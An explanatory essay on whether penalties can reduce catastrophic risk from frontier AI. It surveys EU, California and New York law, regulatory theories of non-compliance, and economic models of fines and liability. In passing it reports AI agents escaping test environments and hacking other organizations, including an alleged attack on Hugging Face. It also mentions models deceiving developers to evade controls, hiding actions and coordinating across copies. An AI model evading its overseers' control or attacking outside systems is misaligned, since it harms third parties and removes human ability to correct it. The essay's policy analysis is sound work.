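# Whether Catastrophic AI Risk Is a Compliance Problem That Sanctions Can Address

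## What it means to call catastrophic AI risk a compliance problem

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many researchers, some of the companies' own employees and several legislatures think such models could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by carrying out cyberattacks that no person ordered. California and New York have roughly defined a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

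Lawmakers in both states and in the European Union have responded with rules on how developers assess, disclose and manage these dangers. A breach is a failure to do what such a rule requires. A sanction is the penalty a public authority imposes for a breach. Sanctions in general range from a warning or a fine to an order suspending the firm's activity. Many regulators use escalating penalties, which grow more severe as a firm repeats or continues a breach.

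To call catastrophic AI risk a compliance problem is to claim that most of the danger would go away if firms obeyed rules that already exist or that somebody could write now. Drunk driving comes close to being a compliance problem, because drivers know what they should do and the hard part is getting them to do it. Surgical infection around 1800 was a different sort of problem, because surgeons who operated with dirty hands broke no rule, and hardly anyone alive could have written the rule they needed. Fines suit the drivers much better than the surgeons, so how much sanctions can reduce AI risk depends largely on which case frontier AI resembles, and it may resemble each in some respects.

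### Breaking a rule and understanding a hazard

Debates about AI penalties often merge the question of whether the developer broke a rule with the question of whether it understood the hazard. Either can be true without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

| | The developer understood the hazard | The developer did not understand the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **It broke a rule** | Tests show that a model gives real help with making a nerve agent. The developer's published safety framework forbids release in that case, and managers release the model anyway to beat a rival. | A team forgets to run a test that the framework promises for every new model. The test would have exposed a hacking ability that nobody at the company expected. |
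| **It broke no rule** | Engineers know that the test environment holding their AI agents is weak. No rule sets a standard for test environments, so they file every document the law requires and carry on. | A developer runs every test in its framework and files every report. After release, copies of the model working for different customers begin to coordinate, which nobody at the company had thought to test. |

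The managers who release the nerve-agent model commit a willful violation because they knowingly break the rule. But a violation can be willful even when the firm misjudges the hazard that the rule addresses. For example, a manager might skip a test she knows is required because she is sure the model is harmless.

Firms also understand hazards to different degrees. A suspected hazard is a danger that a firm knows may exist but has not located or measured. For instance, engineers may assume that their test environment has a flaw that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) could exploit, but not have found it. An unrecognized hazard is one that nobody in the firm has thought of. The difference matters for sanctions because a firm can choose whether to investigate a hazard it suspects. Theorists of regulation make a related distinction between firms that break rules for gain,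 firms that fail because they are disorganized, and firms that do not see the danger.

### The penalties that exist in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets the largest fines. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for firms with a turnover below €500 million. A company that turns over €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission must first find that the provider "intentionally or negligently" infringed the Act's rules, ignored a request for information or answered it misleadingly, failed to carry out a measure that the Commission requested, or refused access to a model for evaluation. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the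 amount.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office has held these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which AI agents left their test environments and hacked other organizations. But a spokesperson said that it had so far "only sent requests for information". The Act exempts research activities, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers what happens during a company's own testing.

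California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each of them must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes, among other things, how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models that it runs only internally. The statute lists these topics but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them, so a company that promises little in its framework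 has few obligations under it.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies to a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or comply with its own framework, or that makes a false or misleading statement the law forbids. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, although a single episode could involve several violations.

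Unlike the European provision, the California clause does not require intent or negligence. As written, it makes a developer that departs from its framework through a clerical error as liable as one that does so on purpose, though a court would probably set a smaller penalty for the error. AGORA's text shows an exception for false statements about catastrophic risk, such as telling the public that a dangerous model is safe. Such a statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

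New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer can yet owe a penalty under it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 while objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of SB 53's definitions word for word. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

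New York's Attorney General may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). This is a mild form of escalating penalty, whereas California's maximum stays the same however often a firm offends. A developer that fails to file its disclosure statement with the state or to correct false information faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). On 17 November, a week after the state opened its registration portal, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

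The amendments made the New York law much weaker in two respects. They lowered the penalty ceilings from $10 million and $30 million, according to the Morrison Foerster law firm alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. They also removed the original bill's prohibition on deploying a frontier model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is described in a summary by the legislative tracking service BillTrack50. SB 53 has no such prohibition either. Under the original bill, releasing an unreasonably dangerous model would itself have broken the law. Under the amended New York law and SB 53, a developer faces the main penalties for failing to document, report, speak truthfully or keep its own promises. A developer that does all four can release a dangerous model without owing either state a penalty under these clauses.

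### What "foreseeable and material" leaves out

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on the scale given above. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, commits a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The legislature excluded some risks that would otherwise qualify, including those from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form. New York uses the same definition.

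The duties to assess and manage risk apply to catastrophic risk as defined, and the definition is limited to "foreseeable" risks. A developer therefore has no duty under SB 53 to plan for a danger that nobody could have foreseen. The choice of word looks deliberate, since the legislature's closing statement of purpose also refers to due care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks".

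How much this excludes depends on whose foresight counts, and the statute does not define "foreseeable." In ordinary negligence law, courts usually ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated, not what the defendant actually anticipated. If a California court read SB 53 the same way, a suspected hazard would nearly always qualify as foreseeable, and a firm could not escape the law by refusing to consider an obvious danger. An unrecognized hazard would qualify only if competent developers elsewhere would have recognized it. It is unclear what a judge would do when experts disagree about a danger.

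Other gaps are unrelated to foresight. Damage that builds up over thousands of small incidents does not count, however large the total. A disaster that happens in a way not on the list does not count either, such as a long blackout after grid operators rely on a model's mistaken advice while supervising it properly. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm summary, adds that the legislature was targeting catastrophe rather than more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation or loss of privacy.

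The reporting duty is also narrow. A developer whose AI agent escapes and breaks into another company without injuring anyone must report it only if the harm amounts to a catastrophic risk come true, or if the model deceived the developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased such a risk. Deception that a test was designed to provoke does not count.

From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Those definitions determine which companies the law covers. The yearly review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, with its list of three routes.

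### Two views of where disaster will come from

Some people expect disaster to come mainly from risks that developers misunderstand, and conclude that escalating penalties would change little. Engineers train a frontier model rather than writing it line by line, so they have to test it to find out what it can do, and tests mostly reveal what the testers thought to look for. A penalty works by changing what a firm expects to pay for a choice, but a firm that believes its model is harmless does not think it is making a dangerous choice. It would release the model whether the fine were $1 million, $30 million or 3% of turnover. It also has strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe, which could ruin the company and kill its staff, so a fine adds little to the motive it already has. California's legislators seem to have accepted part of this argument. Their findings describe a need to follow the frontier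 of research and alert policymakers to serious risks, which suggests they thought some of the risks were not yet widely known.

Others argue that developers already know enough for the law to hold them accountable. The sharpest recent statement of this view is the California Attorney General's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, over a July cyberattack by the company's experimental agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew that its models behaved unpredictably, removed safeguards from them during testing, "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped, and did not follow its own internal policies. These are allegations,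 and the complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. But the argument applies to other developers too. The industry has for years discussed every route to catastrophe that SB 53 lists. The legislature also found that the major developers had adopted safety frameworks before any law required them, and a firm that has planned for a hazard cannot easily claim that it did not foresee it.

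People who stress misunderstanding and people who stress accountability can agree on most of the facts of a case and still interpret it differently. Suppose that Bonta's account is right, and that OpenAI knew its agents might break out but did not know which flaw they would use. Those who stress misunderstanding will say that no fine could have shown the engineers the flaw. Those who stress accountability will reply that a company can take precautions against a breakout without knowing which flaw its agents will use. The words "ignored or missed" in the complaint cover both possibilities. A penalty might have changed the choice of a company that ignored the signs, but a company that missed them may have needed better monitoring more than a stronger motive.

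## How regulatory theory sorts firms that break rules or cause harm

Officials who enforce rules have long had rough theories about why people break them. One of the best known comes from American price controls during the Second World War, and people usually credit it to Chester Bowles, who ran the Office of Price Administration (Cato Institute, 2024). In this theory, about 20% of people subject to a rule will obey it automatically, 5% will try to evade it, and the other 75% will obey as long as they think the 5% will get caught.

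These percentages are folk wisdom rather than measurements. The saying also implies that every breach is a choice, which fits price controls better than safety rules. A grocer could look up the legal price of sugar and charge more anyway. But a factory manager may not know that a safety rule applies, may know about it but lose track of it, or may obey every rule and still have an explosion at the plant.

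### Three images of the firm

In their 1984 essay *The "Criminology of the Corporation" and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies*, the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz noted that people who disagree about how to enforce rules often disagree about why firms break them. The essay drew partly on interviews with inspectors and senior officials at the US food and drug agency and the US workplace safety agency. It described three images of the firm, each suggesting a different role for the regulator.

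An amoral calculator is a firm that cares only about profit. It breaks a rule when it expects to gain more from the breach than it would lose in penalties, given the chance of getting caught. A regulator who faces such a firm should act like a police officer, inspecting often, distrusting excuses and punishing hard enough to make violations unprofitable. Later scholars, including the sociologist Diane Vaughan in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, have questioned how many disasters begin with this kind of calculation.

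A political citizen normally obeys the law because it agrees with the law's goals or believes laws should be obeyed, but it may refuse to follow a rule it considers arbitrary or unreasonable. For instance, a mill owner might leave off a required guard because he is convinced it makes the machine more dangerous. Kagan and Scholz thought the regulator should act like a politician in such cases, by listening to the complaint, explaining the rule, and changing or bending it if the owner has a point. A heavy fine could confirm the owner's belief that the agency is unreasonable.

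An organizationally incompetent firm means to comply but fails. Its managers supervise badly, nobody keeps up with changes in the law, or warnings never reach the people who could act on them. The regulator's job is then closer to a consultant's, which is to find the firm's organizational weaknesses and show it how to fix them. A fine may still help by getting senior managers to pay attention, but they will not learn from it what to fix.

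Kagan and Scholz thought no single image fit all firms. They wanted inspectors to switch between the three roles as each case required, because the wrong role can do damage. A calculating firm can easily exploit an inspector who acts as a consultant, and an inspector who acts as a police officer may make a cooperative firm resentful. Other lists of causes overlap with theirs. The OECD (1993), for example, listed "failure of understanding" first, followed by loss of belief in the law, unfair procedures, the cost of regulation and weak enforcement.

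### Firms that do not know about a hazard

Kagan and Scholz's images do not include a well-meaning firm that faces an unknown hazard. Their incompetent firm fails where better management would have succeeded, but even a very well-managed firm can miss a danger that nobody has discovered.

The closest thing to this type in the older literature comes from the British legal scholar Robert Baldwin. In work published in 1990 and 1995, he classified firms as well or ill intentioned and well or ill informed, which makes four combinations. Baldwin, Hutter and Rothstein restated the scheme in *Risk Regulation, Management and Compliance*, written for the public inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. In *Managing Discretion*, Black (2001) matched two of the combinations to Kagan and Scholz's types and used a third to add a new type, the irrational non-complier. The amoral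 calculator fits the fourth.

| | Well informed | Ill informed |
|---|---|---|
| **Well intentioned** | Political citizen: knows the rules and usually obeys, but rejects some of them on principle | Organizationally incompetent firm: wants to obey, but has weak internal controls or does not know the law well |
| **Ill intentioned** | Amoral calculator: knows the rules and breaks them when that pays | Irrational non-complier: breaks rules to show that it rejects the agency's authority |

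Not knowing about a hazard does not put a firm in the top right cell, which Black explains in terms of "inadequate knowledge of the law." By her account, a chemical company that knows every regulation but has no idea that its new solvent causes cancer is not ill informed. Baldwin and colleagues also distinguish the two kinds of ignorance. They report that ignorance of the law is the most common explanation researchers give for breaches of workplace rules. They treat ignorance of the risks as a related explanation with weaker support, because firms also break rules when they understand the risks and know they are serious.

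So using the grid to describe AI developers that misunderstand their models stretches it. The stretch is reasonable, but ignorance of a hazard needs a different remedy from ignorance of the law. A regulator knows the law and can explain it to a firm in a letter, but it can explain a hazard only if somebody has already found it. The police officer, the politician and the consultant all have some idea of what the firm should be doing differently, while an official facing an unrecognized hazard does not.

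Sometimes several organizations each hold only part of the information needed to predict a harm. Baldwin and colleagues mention public inquiries into child abuse in Britain, which found that this had happened and that people could have acted to prevent the harm. Better management inside any one organization might not have been enough. Something similar could happen in AI if one developer saw a model probe the limits of its test environment, another saw a model hide its actions, and neither told the other.

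A firm can also cause harm in a known way that the rules do not cover. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, argue that regulators should look for undesirable behavior as well as breaches, and should keep checking how far they would fall short of their goals even if every firm complied fully. An agency that counts only violations would treat a firm that causes harm without breaking any rules as a success. Baldwin and Black also warn that agencies that direct inspectors toward the highest known risks tend to miss new ones.

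### Why one firm can fit several types

A single company could behave like four different types of firm in one year. Suppose a frontier AI developer publishes a required document late because the fine is small. In doing so, it acts as an amoral calculator. It acts as a political citizen when it withholds an incident report because its lawyers think the reporting rule is unlawful. It is organizationally incompetent when it loses the results of a safety test because two teams each thought the other had saved them. When it then releases a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for, it is a well-meaning firm facing an unknown hazard.

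Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, as Black summarizes it, that motives can differ between a firm's divisions and levels of management, and can change from one month to the next. Even a single manager can want both to make money and to act responsibly.

Baldwin and Black add that research on nursing homes has cast doubt on whether the reasons for non-compliance are distinct. Classifications also differ in their number of types. Kagan and Scholz had three, while Britain's customs authority once used seven. Baldwin and Black also describe research that identifies five "motivational postures" toward a regulator: commitment, capitulation, resistance, game playing and disengagement. A posture can change if the regulator starts to treat people more or less fairly.

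They think this is still too narrow because it focuses on the firm's relationship with the regulator. A firm's response to a rule also depends on what they call its "attitudinal setting," the habits and assumptions that shape how people in the firm understand the rule. Competition, reputation and the fit between the rule and the firm's own goals also affect the response. A firm might therefore take one rule seriously and treat another as paperwork, without any change in its general character.

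People inside one organization can also see the same regulator differently. Garry Gray and Susan Silbey studied safety practices at several sites and found that some staff saw the regulator as an ally, some as a threat and others as an obstacle. Their views varied with their expertise, their authority and how continuously they dealt with the regulator. At an AI company, a safety researcher might welcome an inspection that worries the head of product.

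This makes it risky to permanently label a company "calculating" or "incompetent". The types work better as explanations of particular breaches. An agency can then ask why the company skipped one test, and might find that it skipped the next for a different reason.

### The dispute over whether firms are calculators by nature

The criminologists Frank Pearce and Steve Tombs did not accept that the calculator was just one type of firm among several. In *Ideology, Hegemony, and Empiricism* (1990), they argued against the idea that corporate lawbreaking necessarily calls for different regulation from other kinds of lawbreaking. They criticized scholars who described most firms as basically law-abiding and favored persuasion over prosecution.

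Pearce and Tombs argued mainly that a corporation in a market economy must make profits to survive, so it has to weigh the cost of safety against the return, whatever its managers are like as people. Decent managers who spend far more on safety than regulators make them spend may lose business to rivals who spend less. Incompetence is hard to treat as a separate cause, since a company that never hires enough safety staff may be disorganized because it decided to save money. Pearce and Tombs concluded that regulators should police corporations much more strictly.

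Keith Hawkins, a British scholar of law and society, was one of their main targets. He had spent time with the officials who enforced water pollution law and found, in Black's summary, that their response depended on the kind of breach and on whether it looked willful and avoidable. Other researchers who followed British inspectors reported something similar. The inspectors generally thought that most firms were inclined to comply, most breaches came from ignorance or incompetence, and calculators were a small minority.

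Hawkins's (1990) reply, *Compliance Strategy, Prosecution Policy, and Aunt Sally* (an Aunt Sally is a straw man), defended a selective approach to enforcement. Corporations commit huge numbers of violations, many of which most people would consider minor, and agencies have few resources. Officials therefore need some discretion over which cases to pursue and how hard. Pearce and Tombs published a response in 1991, and Hawkins answered it that year in *Enforcing regulation. More of the Same from Pearce and Tombs*.

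Neither side had enough evidence for its conclusion. Fieldwork with inspectors shows what inspectors believe about firms, not what managers were thinking. Black cites a study by Genevra Richardson and colleagues which found that officers who preferred to cooperate also tended to blame breaches on causes that cooperation could fix. Their preference for cooperation may have shaped how they explained the breaches.

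Pearce and Tombs's side could point to official reviews of deaths at work. In *Blackspot Construction* (1988), for example, Britain's Health and Safety Executive examined 739 deaths in the building industry and concluded that action by management could have saved lives in about 70% of cases. But preventable deaths do not necessarily result from calculation by managers, since incompetent management would cause them too.

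The structural argument is also hard to test, because it can describe a firm as calculating whether the firm cuts safety spending or raises it to protect its reputation. A narrower claim, that firms respond to penalties as a competent calculator would, is easier to test, but the evidence for it is mixed at best. Scholz (1997) reported that American workplaces became safer after inspectors imposed penalties but that the size of the penalty made little difference. Baldwin, in *The new punitive regulation* (2004), found evidence that even leading companies handle the risk of punishment "in a confused manner." Firms may be as driven by profit as Pearce and Tombs believed and still be bad at working out their chances of being fined.

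More than three decades later, researchers still study the causes of corporate lawbreaking. Simpson and Van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, describe criminologists and regulation scholars as working on the same problems, including what leads to illegal or risky conduct and how far sanctions deter it.

Hawkins's case for discretion seems weaker for frontier AI than for water pollution. The officials he studied faced far more breaches than they could prosecute. The large developers covered by California's law are few, and a breach that could contribute to a catastrophe is not minor. Pearce and Tombs's argument about competition applies more readily, since frontier developers are racing one another. But neither side offers much help to a regulator whose main problem is that nobody has yet recognized the danger.

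### How a regulator might tell the types apart

A regulator sees what a firm did and has to infer why. It can establish that a promised safety test never took place, but that alone doesn't show whether a manager cancelled the test to save a week or an engineer forgot it.

If an agency fines calculating firms but gives confused ones free advice, a calculating firm can avoid the fine by appearing confused. It can blame a software migration, apologize and promise new training. The more lenient the agency is toward honest confusion, the more a firm gains by faking it. Large companies may be especially good at this. Black notes that they tend to know the rules and the likely consequences better than small companies do, and are better able to challenge an official's demands, but that officials often assume they want to comply because they care about their reputations.

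Inspectors already use a range of signs to judge a firm's motives. According to Black, they consider:

- how much time, money and effort the firm spends on the goal of the regulation
- whether its managers and staff take compliance seriously
- whether it has the money and technical knowledge to comply
- how it treats its workers, how quickly they leave and what it rewards them for
- whether it has obeyed in the past, told the agency the truth and acted on earlier demands

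Some of the signs officials use to judge firms are better evidence than others. Officials have guessed at a company's finances from the size of the cars in its parking lot, and have expected trouble from whole occupations, such as scaffolders and second-hand dealers. A firm's size is also a poor guide. *The Impact of Regulations on Firms* (2004), which drew on interviews at biotechnology start-ups, found that small firms do not necessarily know less about the law or care less about safety than large ones.

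A firm's record is probably the most useful item on the list, because an excuse becomes less believable each time a firm repeats it. But regulators of frontier AI have little record to consult, because the laws they enforce are so new.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a way for regulators to find out which type of firm they are dealing with. The regulator starts with persuasion and moves up a pyramid of sanctions only if the firm fails to cooperate, from warnings and civil penalties to criminal penalties and the loss of a license. A willing firm should respond near the bottom, so the regulator does not have to guess its motives in advance. Baldwin and Black point out that this approach may not suit potentially catastrophic risks, where a regulator may need to start near the top. The approach also requires repeated dealings between the regulator and the firm, but an AI developer's first serious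 breach could cause the disaster.

Braithwaite later suggested matching the response to the firm's motives and abilities. As Baldwin and Black describe his revised scheme, regulators would deter rational firms and stop incompetent and irrational ones from operating, for example by revoking their licenses. Kagan and Scholz, by contrast, would have the regulator act as a consultant to incompetent firms. Braithwaite's scheme would make pretending to be incompetent much less attractive, since a firm that convinced the regulator might have to close. But an honest, disorganized firm might have to close too, and the threat of closure may not be credible if a government depends on the firm's products.

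An investigator with access to a company's records could check whether its mistakes consistently benefit it. A disorganized firm should make some errors that cost it money, such as running the same test twice or delaying a launch because someone misread a rule. If every error saves money or time, it is harder to believe that the errors are accidental. The timing of breaches can also help, since a calculating firm has reason to behave better when it expects an inspection, while a disorganized firm often makes mistakes even then.

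A firm's response to a warning also helps show which type it is. A firm that did not know a rule should be able to fix the problem and keep it fixed. An incompetent firm may try sincerely and then slip back because its organization is still weak. A calculator might repair exactly what the inspector saw and leave the same fault in the next building. Political citizens are usually easier to identify because they argue, though a calculator can pretend to object on principle when that serves its interests.

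Internal messages are the most direct evidence of motive. A memo comparing the cost of a test with the likely fine strongly suggests calculation, while a warning left unread in a shared inbox suggests disorganization. Missing records are harder to interpret, because the firm may have been careless about keeping them or may have told its staff not to write things down.

None of these records can prove that a hazard was unknown. A firm's claim that it didn't know is more believable if competent rivals missed the same danger, independent experts had not described it, and the firm had paid people to search for problems and let them follow up what they found. The claim is less believable if an engineer proposed the test that would have exposed the danger and a manager turned it down. The manager could honestly say that nobody knew what the test would have shown, but the firm suspected a hazard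 and chose not to investigate it.

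## How a penalty changes a firm's choice, and where ignorance stops it

A manager who turns down a safety test is betting that the test would not find anything important. Economists' standard model of such bets shows fairly precisely when a penalty would change the manager's mind. The model assumes that the firm is a competent amoral calculator. Few real firms are so orderly, but if the threat of a penalty would not change a perfect calculator's decision, it probably won't change a disorganized firm's either.

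### Fines for breaking a rule

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offense if he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and resources in other ways. Offenders can therefore have the same motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. He meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery and murder. He noted that nearly all theories of crime predict fewer offenses when either the chance of conviction or the punishment rises, though the effect might be negligible. People with experience of the courts generally thought the chance of conviction mattered more than the punishment.

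For a company, the reasoning comes down to one comparison. Suppose a rule names a precaution that costs *c*. The regulator catches a firm that skips it with probability *d*, and then imposes a fine of *F*. A firm that cares only about its average result will comply if

*c* ≤ *d* × *F*

As a precaution, a frontier AI developer might run a long series of tests before releasing a model, at a cost of $200 million in staff time and delay. If the regulator catches one violator in five and the fine is $1.5 billion, skipping the tests costs the firm $300 million on average, so it will run them.

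The firm will run the tests even if it thinks they are pointless, because it owes the fine for skipping them whether or not anyone gets hurt. The fine makes the firm act on what the regulator knows or believes about the tests. A penalty can therefore work on a firm that doesn't know whether the tests are worthwhile, as long as someone in government does.

A fine can easily be too small to change the firm's choice. If the regulator caught only one violator in ten, skipping the tests would cost $150 million on average, less than running them, so the firm would skip them. At 20% detection, California's maximum penalty for a violation would cost the firm an average of $200,000, a thousandth of what the tests cost. The European cap would allow a $1.5 billion fine only if the company's turnover were at least $50 billion.

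A regulator can also require the wrong precaution, or not know which one to require. The legal economist Steven Shavell treated this as a reason to consider making firms pay for harm instead. His *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* identified four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or the firms know more about the risk, whether a firm could pay for all the harm it did, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run. A frontier AI developer usually knows more about its model than any official does, which favors liability, but a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns, which favors regulation.

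### Liability for causing harm

Under liability, a firm pays if there is a disaster and decides for itself how to avoid one, so nobody has to specify precautions in advance. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, set out the basic model, in which the social goal is to minimize the cost of care plus the probability of an accident times the harm. A firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes faces the same total, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes it.

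For a single precaution, the firm's test becomes

*c* ≤ *b* × min(*L*, *W*)

Here *L* is the amount the firm would owe after a disaster, and *W* is everything it has to lose. The expression min(*L*, *W*) means the smaller of the two, since nobody can collect more than the firm has. The term *b* is how much the firm believes the precaution would lower the probability of disaster. The firm's belief matters because the firm has to choose before anyone learns the true probability.

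Suppose the developer is worth $300 billion and would owe $1 trillion after a catastrophe. Its engineers are considering a hazard, perhaps the model's ability to break out of test environments. If the hazard is real, the model has a 3% chance of causing the catastrophe, and the $200 million precaution would cut that to 2%. If the hazard is not real, the precaution achieves nothing.

A firm that is sure the hazard is real values the precaution at 1% of $300 billion, or $3 billion, and takes it. A firm that thinks there is only a 5% chance that the hazard is real values the same precaution at 5% of $3 billion, or $150 million. This is less than the precaution costs, so the firm does not take it.

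The doubtful firm might still pay for an inquiry that would settle whether the hazard is real. There is a 5% chance that it is, in which case the firm would take the precaution and be $2.8 billion better off. The inquiry is therefore worth up to 5% of $2.8 billion, or $140 million.

| Firm's estimate of the chance that the hazard is real | Value of the precaution to the firm | Does it take the $200 million precaution? | Most it would pay for a conclusive inquiry |
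|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3 billion | Yes | Nothing |
| 5% | $150 million | No | $140 million |
| 1% | $30 million | No | $28 million |
| 0% | Nothing | No | Nothing |

The inquiry is worth most to a firm that is undecided about taking the precaution. In this example, the firm becomes willing to take it at an estimate of about 6.7%, and at that estimate it would pay up to $187 million to know for certain. Above 6.7%, the firm will take the precaution anyway, so an inquiry can only save it from spending money on a precaution it doesn't need.

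Tests are rarely conclusive in practice. If a test would catch a real hazard only half the time, its value to the firm with the 5% estimate falls to $70 million, so weak tests reduce the incentive to look for hazards.

### Firms that cannot pay for a catastrophe

Raising the liability from $1 trillion to $10 trillion would not further deter the doubtful firm. The firm has only $300 billion to lose and would already lose all of it at $1 trillion, so every figure in the table would stay the same.

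Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Penalties beyond what it can pay add no deterrence. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), the classic analysis, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might be liable for $100,000. That person will treat the accident as if the liability were $30,000. Likewise, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on its safety.

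Judgment-proofness and ignorance are separate problems, as the example shows. If the developer could pay the full $1 trillion, the precaution would be worth $500 million to it at an estimate of 5%, and it would act. Limited assets therefore stop the firm with the 5% estimate as much as doubt does. At an estimate of 1%, the precaution would be worth only $100 million even to a firm with unlimited assets, so the firm would still do nothing.

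The gap between society's threshold and the firm's grows with the size of the disaster. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, society would want the precaution whenever the hazard had at least a 2% chance of being real. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, 0.2% would be enough. In both cases, the firm will wait until its estimate reaches 6.7%.

The $3 billion also overstates the law's effect. Customers and investors would leave a developer that had caused a catastrophe, whatever the courts did. If their leaving would destroy $200 billion of the firm's value, liability could take only the remaining $100 billion, and would account for $1 billion of the $3 billion. If the catastrophe would destroy the firm's entire value even without liability, liability would add nothing to the owners' motive to avoid it.

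Limited assets also distort the decision to release a model. Suppose the firm knows the hazard is real, takes the precaution, and expects $10 billion in profit from the release. The remaining 2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss to the world of $20 billion. But the firm can lose only $300 billion, so it counts its own expected loss as $6 billion and releases the model.

Shavell discussed several remedies in the 1986 article. A government could require a minimum level of assets, though this shuts out some firms that could have paid for the average harm they cause. Shavell raised the same concern about excluding firms with few assets in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). A court could extend liability to a parent company that has money of its own at stake and some control over the firm. Regulators could order the precaution directly,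 if they know enough to choose it.

Prosecutors could also threaten managers with prison, since people have more to lose than their company's assets. Shavell noted that imprisonment is costly for society. Like liability, the threat of prison after a disaster has little effect on a manager who thinks the chance of disaster is almost zero, because that manager will think the chance of prison is almost zero too.

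### Two liability rules and the decision to find out

This section has so far assumed that the firm must pay for any disaster it causes, a rule lawyers call strict liability. Under the more common rule, negligence, the firm pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. According to Shavell's survey, courts mostly reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. If courts set the standard correctly and firms can pay in full, both rules lead to the same level of care.

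Shavell found that negligence gives a stronger incentive than strict liability to a firm that can't pay in full. Under strict liability, the precaution in the example lowers the firm's chance of having to pay from 3% to 2%. Under negligence, if the court would have required that precaution, taking it removes the liability altogether. This makes the precaution worth 5% of 3% of $300 billion, or $450 million, to the firm with the 5% estimate, compared with $150 million under strict liability, so the firm now takes it.

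This advantage exists partly because the model is simple. In real negligence cases, plaintiffs usually have to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm, and a firm that expects them to fail has less reason to take the precaution. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) also shows that strict liability can produce more care than negligence if precautions require money instead of effort. The intuition is that victims cannot collect money that the firm has already spent on safety. This effect would be tiny for a firm worth $300 billion that spends $200 million on safety.

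A bigger difficulty is that under negligence the court must work out how much care the firm should have taken and how much it took, whereas under strict liability it only has to measure the harm. If the court can't observe some kind of care, such as how closely engineers read an AI agent's logs, it can't make that care part of the standard, and the firm has no legal reason to take it. Negligence also does little to discourage the release itself, because a firm that meets the standard owes nothing for any harm that still occurs.

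The choice of rule matters even more for whether a firm investigates. The main early analysis is Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes it as showing that strict liability leads firms to gather the right amount of information, because a firm that pays for all harm gets the full benefit of learning how to avoid it. Under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule, such as whether courts consider the firm's decision to become informed or only the care it took.

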